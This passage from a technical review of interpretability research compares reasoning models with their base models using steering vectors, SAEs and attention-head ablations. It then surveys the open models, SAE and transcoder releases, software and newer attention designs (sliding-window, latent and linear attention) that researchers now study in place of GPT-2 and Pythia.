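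The base model writes the solution to a problem while the reasoning model processes the same text. Where the two predict different tokens, the SAE is used to select a kind of step from the reasoning model's activations, and the matching vector steers the base model. The researchers call this combination a hybrid. Three of the pairs share the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, so they allow the fairest comparison. The table gives accuracy on two sets of maths problems.

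| Reasoning model | Training | GSM8K: base → hybrid → reasoning model | MATH500: base → hybrid → reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 70% → 96% → 97% | 61% → 82% → 96% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Imitating R1 | 69% → 78% → 98% | 61% → 66% → 98% |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 70% → 78% → 98% | 61% → 66% → 98% |

Across three sets of problems, the hybrids closed an average of 76% of the gap for the four ORZ models. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for the other models, which seems to include QwQ, since the four distillations alone average about 8%. For the two smallest distillations, the hybrids closed essentially none of the gap.

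They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while distillation teaches it new ones. The claim about reinforcement learning has good support. Steering affected only 5% to 12% of tokens in the ORZ hybrids. In tests on two of these models, replacing the steering vectors with random ones lowered accuracy below the base model's, and choosing the kind of step at random reduced recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. However, the hybrid gets a lot of help, because the reasoning model determines where to steer and towards what.

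The claim about distillation is less secure. R1's wording may differ so much from Qwen's that a dozen vectors can't reproduce it, even if the base model could take the same steps in its own words. Venhoff and colleagues accept that the low recovery may come partly from how they trained the vectors. They also argue that the two kinds of model perform about equally well, which is true only at 32 billion parameters. At 1.5 billion, the distilled model scores 93% on MATH500 and the ORZ model scores 59%.

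A distilled model is therefore a risky stand-in for one trained purely by reinforcement learning. It may be a better stand-in for R1, because R1 also went through supervised fine-tuning, and QwQ, which had both kinds of training, behaved like the distilled models. QwQ is limited evidence, though, because it is only one model with mixed training.

### Where backtracking comes from

*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) found that the distilled models try many approaches and return to earlier steps in their text, whereas base models follow a more linear path. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025), Ward, Lin and colleagues asked how much of this backtracking R1-Distill-Llama-8B had inherited from its base, Llama 3.1 8B.

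They ran both models on reasoning text that the distilled model had written. In each model, they averaged the layer-10 activations from 8 to 13 tokens before each point where the reasoning backtracked, and subtracted the overall average activation. The two vectors were similar, with a cosine of about 0.74. They then added each vector to each model and counted how often the model wrote "wait" or "hmm".

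The vector from the base model made the distilled model backtrack about as much as the distilled model's own vector did. Neither vector made the base model, Llama, backtrack. Some of what triggers backtracking was therefore already present in Llama, but only the distilled model backtracks in response. The vector hardly points towards the word "wait" in the unembedding matrix, so it doesn't simply promote that word.

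Venhoff and colleagues tested the same pair and recovered almost none of the gap. The two results are consistent, because distillation may have taught Llama a new response to an existing signal. A steering vector could then strengthen the signal in the base model without producing the response.

Ward and colleagues found only part of the mechanism behind backtracking. The direction is active in much of the text, sometimes without any backtracking, and backtracking also occurs without the direction. They tested one model and describe the result as an existence proof.

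### New attention heads

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, report a larger change, in which new attention heads specialised for reasoning emerge. They call a head emergent if it belongs to the reasoning model's circuit for a set of problems but not to the base model's. The head itself is present in both models, because training does not add heads to the network.

When Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on reasoning text, many heads joined the circuit and most stayed. About half of them joined within the first 100 steps. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, fewer heads joined, and they came and went as the reward rose and fell. This agrees with the finding that reinforcement learning changes a model less than fine-tuning on reasoning text does. In DeepSeek's distillations, about two-thirds of the base model's circuit heads remained. In models that can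 switch reasoning on and off, Park and colleagues found no heads dedicated to thinking.

They zeroed groups of roughly five to ten heads in two distilled models to test whether the emergent heads matter. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024 and on problems from the AMC, an easier competition.

| Heads zeroed | 1.5B: AIME | 1.5B: AMC | 7B: AIME | 7B: AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 66.2% | 40.0% | 81.9% |
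| Emergent heads | 26.6% | 59.0% | 53.3% | 78.3% |
| Heads only in the base model's circuit | 30.0% | 53.0% | 53.3% | 83.1% |
| Heads from a circuit for trivia questions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% | 79.5% |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the drop from 30.0% to 26.6% is one problem. In the 7B model, removing the emergent heads raised the AIME score by four problems. Removing heads that the 1.5B model uses for trivia questions had by far the largest effect. Those heads may do something reasoning depends on, or zeroing them may break a small model. The same doubt applies to Park and colleagues' strongest result, that zeroing about ten emergent heads in their own fine-tuned model reduced most scores to near zero.

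The method used to find these circuits is also poorly suited to studying reasoning. It contrasts how the reasoning model opens an answer (e.g. "Okay, so I have this problem") with how the base model does (e.g. "To determine the molecular"), so some emergent heads may control how an answer begins. As with the IOI heads in Pythia, a new set of heads doesn't necessarily mean a new mechanism.

### Reasoning features and the word "wait"

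Researchers use SAEs to look for reasoning inside a model without choosing a task in advance. They usually run the SAE on reasoning text and on ordinary text, then pick the features that are more active on the reasoning text. Because the two kinds of text also differ in wording, this method would also select a feature that only detects the word "wait".

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested this in six models, including R1-Distill-Llama-8B, for which they used a 65,536-feature SAE that Galichin and colleagues had trained on chats and reasoning text. For each combination of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from web text. They then inserted into web text a few of the words that most strongly activated each feature. If a feature tracked reasoning, this should have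 had little effect on its activation.

Between 45% and 90% of the features became more active. In the R1 distillation, 77% did when the reasoning text was maths problems and 59% when it was general questions. These percentages include weak effects. With only large effects counted, the R1 distillation's percentages fall to 46% for maths problems and 25% for general questions.

Ma and colleagues used a language model to suggest what each remaining feature detected and to try to write two kinds of counterexample: text without reasoning that activated the feature, and rewordings of real reasoning that didn't. They examined 248 features this way, 40 of them from the R1 distillation, and judged none to be a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

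They also suggest why SAEs might favour such phrases. Training penalises an SAE for each feature it uses. A recurring word needs only one feature, while reasoning that takes a different form each time would need many weak ones, which the penalty removes first.

The result is a strong reason to distrust labels based only on when a feature is active, but weaker evidence that SAEs contain nothing about reasoning. The researchers cut the text into pieces of 64 tokens, a few sentences at most, so they could not detect a feature that follows an argument across a page. The standard is also strict, since a handful of counterexamples can disqualify a feature that is right most of the time. Testing a feature with an agreed meaning, such as one for French text, would be a useful control. Ma and colleagues add that reasoning may be spread over many features, which their test doesn't rule out.

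In a reasoning model, words and reasoning are hard to separate. Each "wait" the model writes becomes part of its input and makes a correction more likely to follow. A feature that only detects or promotes "wait" could therefore still be part of how the model corrects itself. Testing this requires changing the feature and measuring the effect on the final answer. When Ma and colleagues strengthened three features in Gemma 3 12B, accuracy on hard problems stayed the same or fell.

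### Components and whole answers

Findings about a base model's components are a good starting point for studying a reasoning model trained from it, because training begins with the base model's weights. Head 5 in layer 10 is the same head before and after training, so a researcher can check it directly. No such match exists between GPT-2 and Llama. The distilled Qwen that Choe and colleagues traced also still relied on early attention to recall facts, as its base model did. An induction head found in Qwen2.5-32B therefore probably still works as one in ORZ-32B. This is somewhat less certain for R1-Distill-32B, where more of the weights have changed. Researchers could check both with little effort by running the repeated-sequence test and an ablation in all three models.

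GPT-2 research is much less useful for explaining whole answers, because no circuit found in GPT-2 spans a text that the model wrote itself. Its methods are still useful once resampling has found a sentence that matters. In the base-16 problem, a researcher could hold the first twelve sentences fixed and use activation patching to find what makes the model begin the thirteenth, but that would explain only one choice in one text. To claim that a component causes correct answers, a researcher has to alter it throughout the reasoning, generate many complete answers and compare how often they are right. The uncertainty in such comparisons is large. Bogdan and colleagues ran their unaltered model 16 times on each of 32 problems, and the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy was still 56% to 72%.

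## The open models that have replaced GPT-2 and Pythia

Researchers can test a GPT-2 finding on a newer model only if its weights are public. Many studies also need SAEs or transcoders, and few academic groups can afford to train them for every layer of a large model. Models that already have publicly released sets are therefore much easier to study.

### Counting the models in use

Nobody seems to have counted which models interpretability papers use across the field. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) counted them for one topic, what language models know about syntax, in 337 articles that appeared by July 2025. BERT, a Google model from 2018 that fills in missing words, accounted for 30% of the results. BERT, GPT-2 and two relatives of BERT together accounted for 62%. But the review covers several years and the number of articles peaked in 2022, so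 these figures don't show which models researchers choose now.

In late November 2026, Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the features and neurons of language models, listed 43 models. Of these, 21 were Gemma models, 12 were Qwen, three were Llama and two were OLMo, while GPT-2 and Pythia had one each. These counts reflect which models have tools available, which may differ from which models people study most. Neuronpedia also lists each size and chat version separately, which raises Gemma's total because Google has released tools for many versions of it.

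### Gemma 2 and Gemma 3

Gemma 2 comes in sizes of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Google publishes the weights but not the training data. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) provides more than 400 sparse autoencoders for these models. They cover attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream in every layer of the two smaller models and in selected layers of the largest.

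These SAEs capture most, but not all, of the variation in the model's activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured the error of 44 released SAEs on Wikipedia text. In layer 6 of Gemma 2 2B, an SAE with about 38 active features per token missed 23% of the variance, and one with about 76 still missed 19%. An explanation built only from these features leaves out any information in the missing variance.

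In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) extended the work to the five Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. For both the base and chat versions, they released SAEs for the same three places in every layer and a transcoder for every MLP. They made the chat SAEs by training the base model's SAEs further on conversations, so most features should have a counterpart in the other version. This helps researchers study what chat training changes.

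Many of the transcoders have a skip connection, a direct linear path from the MLP's input to its predicted output. If $f(x)$ holds the feature activations for an input $x$, the prediction is

$$\hat{y} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}} + W_{\mathrm{skip}}\,x$$

A linear skip connection could capture the general shrinking that closed gates cause in a gated MLP. McDougall and colleagues found that skip connections lowered the error for a given number of active features. That fits the closed-gate explanation, but a skip connection would help with any linear part of the MLP's computation, and they didn't test what the skip connections had learned.

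For the two smallest models, they also trained cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A single feature can then replace near-copies that would otherwise appear in several layers. They compared attribution graphs from cross-layer and single-layer transcoders for the chat version of Gemma 3 1B, using a prompt that introduces an abbreviation, "The National Data Authority (N". The cross-layer transcoders needed fewer features to account for any given share of the influence on the output. They report that this was generally true, but show only this prompt.

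Researchers tracing circuits in a larger Gemma 3 model have to use the single-layer transcoders. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends the ones with skip connections and suggests using about 16,000 features per layer instead of 262,000 to save compute. The page for Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* describes a folder of cross-layer transcoders, but the technical paper lists them only for the 270-million and 1-billion models.

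### Llama 3 and the R1 distillations

Meta's Llama 3 models range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and also have public weights and private training data. Most of the tools are for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama Scope, from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, covers every layer of that model. It includes transcoders as well as SAEs for the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs, according to *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which compares the main releases. OpenMOSS trained them on SlimPajama, a public text dataset, so other groups can repeat the training. Researchers also found neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that seem to mean "say a capital".

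The interpretability company Goodfire has released an SAE for Llama 3.3 70B. An SAE reads only the layer it was trained on, so researchers can use this one to see what the model represents at that layer, but not to trace a circuit from input to output. Neuronpedia also hosts an Anthropic tool called a natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a description in words, for both Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B.

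The OpenMOSS team has also released Llama Scope R1, a set of SAEs for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. DeepSeek made that model by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, so researchers have SAEs for a model before and after it learned to write R1-style reasoning. In this pair of models, Ward and colleagues found that a vector from the base model makes the distilled model backtrack. Comparing features across the two sets of SAEs may take extra work, because feature 500 in one needn't correspond to feature 500 in the other unless the second set was initialized from the first.

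### Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5

Qwen3 has six dense models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and two mixture-of-experts models. Researchers can use the range of sizes to check whether a mechanism changes with scale, as they did with Pythia. However, Alibaba does not publish the training data or a series of checkpoints comparable to Pythia's.

Alibaba's Qwen team released its own SAEs with *Qwen-Scope* (2026). They cover the residual stream at every layer of seven models.

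| Model | Type | Layers | Features per SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Dense | 28 | 32,000 |
| Qwen3-8B | Dense | 36 | 64,000 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixture of experts | 48 | 32,000 or 128,000 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Dense | 24 | 32,000 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Dense | 32 | 64,000 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Dense | 64 | 80,000 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Mixture of experts | 40 | 32,000 or 128,000 |

The feature counts are rounded. All the SAEs are for base models except those for Qwen3.5-27B, which are for the chat version.

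In one of the Qwen team's examples, a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team ranked the SAE features by their activity on that answer and found that one for Chinese text was very active. When they suppressed it during generation, the model answered in English throughout. In another example, strengthening a feature for classical Chinese made the model continue a modern story in a classical style. Both examples were chosen to illustrate the method, so they don't show how often it works. The team also penalised language-specific features during fine-tuning to make the model mix languages less often.

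Qwen-Scope covers only the residual stream, and mostly base models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features* adds SAEs for attention and MLP outputs in the chat versions of Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. It uses a public dataset, whereas Qwen-Scope uses private text from Alibaba's pretraining data. The private text is probably closer to what the models saw in training, but nobody outside Alibaba can reproduce SAEs trained on it. Neuronpedia has also published skip transcoders for Qwen3-4B.

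For other sizes, researchers may have to train their own SAEs. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) trained them for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, using a sample of the text Hugging Face used to train SmolLM2. For the older Qwen2.5 family, Neuronpedia lists an SAE for the 7-billion-parameter chat model.

### Comparing SAEs from different developers

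Developers differ in how they treat unusually large activations, which affects any comparison between their SAEs. In Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, these activations occur mostly at the first token of a text. Their vectors can be so much longer than the others that an SAE would spend much of its training on reconstructing them. The Qwen team therefore left out the largest activations but, as *Massive Activations* points out, didn't specify the cutoff. The developers of both Gemma Scope releases and Llama Scope instead excluded the special tokens that mark the start, end and padding of a text.

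A researcher who includes the first token when testing an SAE could therefore measure a much higher error than its developers reported. The SAE's features at that token may also be unreliable, which matters for studying attention heads that attend to the start of the text when they are otherwise inactive.

McDougall and colleagues add that researchers still don't agree on how to measure an SAE's quality. A low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that people can interpret the features, or that changing them has the expected effect.

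### OLMo and gpt-oss

The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) are the closest successors to Pythia, because Ai2 publishes the training data, code and intermediate checkpoints along with the weights. OLMo 3 has versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Neuronpedia lists SAEs for both, made by independent researchers. The public training data allows some analyses that aren't possible with Llama and Qwen. For example, OLMoTrace, a tool discussed by Barez and colleagues, finds passages in a model's output that appear word for word in its training data. Researchers studying factual recall could also check how often a fact appears in that data.

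The "again" neuron is in OLMo-7B, and Xu ran some of the induction-head ablations on OLMo 1B. Both models belong to the first OLMo generation, so these findings would need to be tested separately on OLMo 3.

OpenAI's gpt-oss models have about 21 and 117 billion parameters. OpenAI published the weights of these reasoning models but not their training data or a base version, so researchers can't compare the model before and after it learned to reason. Neuronpedia lists Andy Arditi's SAEs for the smaller model, which is also one of the two models in which Lasy and colleagues used SAE features to predict routing.

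### Which model suits which purpose

GPT-2 small is still useful for testing a method against a known answer. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* tests whether cross-layer transcoders trained on GPT-2 small recover its known circuit for the greater-than task, in which the model must complete a date with a later year. Goodfire chose this task partly because the circuit relies heavily on MLPs, which transcoders are meant to analyse.

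The table suggests models for five purposes, based on the tools available.

| Purpose | Models | Why they suit it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a method | GPT-2 small, then Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-2 has known circuits; the others have SAEs for every layer | GPT-2 can't do the harder tasks on which methods differ |
| Tracing circuits | Gemma 3 1B, or Qwen3-4B for a larger model | Skip transcoders for both, and cross-layer ones for Gemma | The features miss part of what the MLPs do |
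| Following training | Pythia and OLMo 3 | Public data and checkpoints; Pythia also has several seeds | Pythia's design is old; OLMo 3 has only two sizes |
| Studying reasoning | R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Open-Reasoner-Zero | SAEs before and after distillation; Open-Reasoner-Zero learned by reinforcement learning alone | The distilled model learned by imitating R1 |
| Studying experts | Qwen3-30B-A3B, gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE | Qwen-Scope covers every layer of the Qwen model; OLMoE's data is public | SAEs on the residual stream don't separate the experts' contributions |

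### Software

The TransformerLens library gives the components of different models the same names, so a researcher can write an experiment for GPT-2 and run it on Llama with few changes. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) used it to repeat a study of GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B and then run the same experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, used it for 12 Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with up to 9 billion parameters. Each ran on a single 48-gigabyte graphics card, so moving on from GPT-2 needn't require a large cluster. The drawback of common names is that someone has to adapt the library to each new kind of layer.

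nnsight takes a more general approach. It runs a model's existing PyTorch code and lets researchers read or change the values inside it. This should make new architectures accessible sooner, but the components keep whatever names the developers gave them, so an experiment may need rewriting for each family.

circuit-tracer, by Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, draws attribution graphs. It needs transcoders for the model's MLPs, so the choice of models depends on which transcoders exist. Neuronpedia runs it online, with a graph from Gemma 2 2B as its example. The method holds attention patterns fixed at their values on a particular prompt. This makes the direct connections between transcoder features linear, so it can calculate how much one feature contributes to another. The resulting graph shows what attention moved between tokens but doesn't explain why a head attended where it did.

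### Sliding windows and latent attention

Newer models also have changes to attention that GPT-2's successors from 2023 and 2024 mostly lacked. The table shows where three of these changes appear.

| Change | Models that use it |
|---|---|
| Sliding-window attention in some layers | Gemma 2, Gemma 3, OLMo 3 |
| Latent attention | DeepSeek V2, V3 and R1 |
| Linear attention in some layers | Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5, OLMo Hybrid |

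Raschka notes that every other layer in Gemma 2 limits attention to a window of 4,096 tokens. Gemma 3 shortens the window to 1,024 tokens, which is also the length of the longest text GPT-2 can process. Any prompt from a GPT-2 experiment therefore fits inside either window, and on such a prompt these layers work the same as ordinary attention.

If a phrase in a longer text recurs after 3,000 tokens, an induction head in Gemma 3 can attend to the first occurrence only if the head is in a full-attention layer, and only a sixth of the layers are of that kind. The same would apply to the receiver heads that Bogdan and colleagues found in reasoning models, because those heads attend to distant sentences. A researcher looking for either kind of head in Gemma 3 should use long texts and check the full-attention layers first.

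Patching the compressed vector that latent attention stores for a token changes what every head in the layer can match and copy. This change is even broader than patching a shared key under grouped-query attention. DeepSeek's distillations keep the architecture of Qwen2.5 or Llama 3, so they don't have latent attention. They can help researchers understand R1's style of reasoning but not its attention layers.

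### Linear attention

Linear attention is a larger change. An ordinary head keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens. A linear head keeps a single matrix $S$ of fixed size and updates it at every token. In the simplest version, with queries, keys and values as rows of numbers, the head computes

$$S_i = S_{i-1} + k_i^\top v_i, \qquad \mathrm{output}_i = q_i S_i = \sum_{j\le i} (q_i\cdot k_j)\,v_j$$

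The sum looks like ordinary attention without the softmax. If keys and values have 128 numbers each, $S$ has 16,384 entries, as many as an ordinary head stores for 64 tokens. $S$ stays the same size as the text gets longer, so the linear head takes less memory than an ordinary head beyond 64 tokens.

A fixed matrix can't keep everything, so newer versions also erase. Hugging Face's *OLMo Hybrid* describes a model that alternates full attention with Gated DeltaNet layers, which use the rule

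$$S_i = \alpha_i\,(I - \beta_i k_i^\top k_i)\,S_{i-1} + \beta_i k_i^\top v_i$$

Here $\alpha_i$, between 0 and 1, makes the whole memory fade, and $\beta_i$ sets how strongly the new value replaces whatever was stored under the same key. Because the keys have length 1, setting $\beta_i = 1$ gives $k_i S_i = v_i$, so looking up a key just after its update returns only the new value.

If a text mentions "Mary Smith", then "Mary Jones", and then "Mary" again, an ordinary induction head can attend to both "Smith" and "Jones". But if a linear head stores each surname under a key that means "the previous token was Mary", "Jones" completely overwrites "Smith". With a smaller $\beta_i$ or slightly different keys, some of "Smith" would remain. A test for induction heads that uses each phrase only once wouldn't reveal this difference.

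Gated DeltaNet layers have no softmax attention pattern to inspect, but researchers can calculate something similar. Write $M_m = \alpha_m(I - \beta_m k_m^\top k_m)$ for the erasing step at token $m$. Applying the update rule repeatedly gives

$$\mathrm{output}_i = \sum_{j\le i} A_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \beta_j\; q_i\, M_i M_{i-1}\cdots M_{j+1}\, k_j^\top$$

The number $A_{ij}$ is how much of token $j$'s value reaches token $i$. A researcher could use it to look for previous-token and induction patterns, or hold it fixed when drawing an attribution graph. Unlike ordinary attention weights, these numbers can be negative and needn't add up to one. They also depend on every token between $j$ and $i$. Patching one token's key can therefore change how much later tokens receive from that token and all the tokens before it.

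### Interpretability work on hybrid models

Hybrid models mix linear layers with ordinary attention. Researchers have begun to study them, mainly through the residual stream, which works as it does in GPT-2. Qwen-Scope covers four Qwen3.5 models. *REINS-SAE*, from a 2026 conference paper on steering refusals, provides residual-stream SAEs for Qwen3.5-2B and all 32 layers of Qwen3.5-4B. These SAEs can show what a hybrid represents after each layer, but not how a linear layer selected the information it wrote there. SAEs trained on the linear layers' own outputs would help separate their contributions from those of the MLPs.

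Wang, Ge and colleagues found an induction circuit in Mamba, which updates a fixed-size state, as linear layers do. This gives some reason to expect that functions will carry over to linear layers. A hybrid could have less need for such a circuit in its linear layers, because its ordinary attention layers can do the same job. Barez and colleagues list transfer beyond transformers among the field's open problems.

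Support in general software is arriving quickly. Hugging Face added OLMo Hybrid to its Transformers library in February 2026, before Ai2 announced the model. The documentation recommends a separate library that makes the linear layers much faster, but the model runs without it in plain PyTorch. The slower version may be better for interpretability, since optimised code often combines steps without exposing the intermediate values that a researcher wants to read or change.

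### How long the replacements will stay representative

The first replacements already have successors. Nanda recommended Qwen3 as a default in September 2025. By March 2026, Alibaba had released Qwen3.5, which Ai2's *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* (2026) lists as a hybrid model. Neuronpedia now includes Qwen3.6-27B, and an individual developer has published *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, with SAEs for all 64 layers of an even newer model. Llama's architecture has also changed, from a dense MLP in every layer of Llama 3 to experts in every other layer of Llama 4.

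Hybrids may well become more common. Ai2 (2026) reported in its newsletter that OLMo Hybrid matched OLMo 3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, after training on 49% fewer tokens. This is one developer's result on one benchmark, but a reduction that large would give other developers a strong reason to switch. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* also lists hybrids from Nvidia, IBM and Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi.

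Methods for studying gated neurons, or for applying SAEs to the residual stream, should remain useful on Qwen3.5, because linear-attention layers don't change how those neurons work or what kind of input the SAEs take. Claims about where attention heads are, how many a model needs and how they select a token are less likely to hold, because many of the layers that would have contained those heads now work differently.

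The OLMo models offer an unusually good way to test this. OLMo Hybrid has 7 billion parameters and is largely comparable to OLMo 3 7B, except that Gated DeltaNet layers replace the sliding-window layers. Researchers could look for induction in both models, ablate the responsible components and compare the damage. They could then repeat the test with phrases whose continuation changes partway through the text, where overwriting in the linear layers should matter most. Each model has only one training run, so small differences could be due to chance, but the comparison would avoid most of the problems of comparing Pythia with Qwen.
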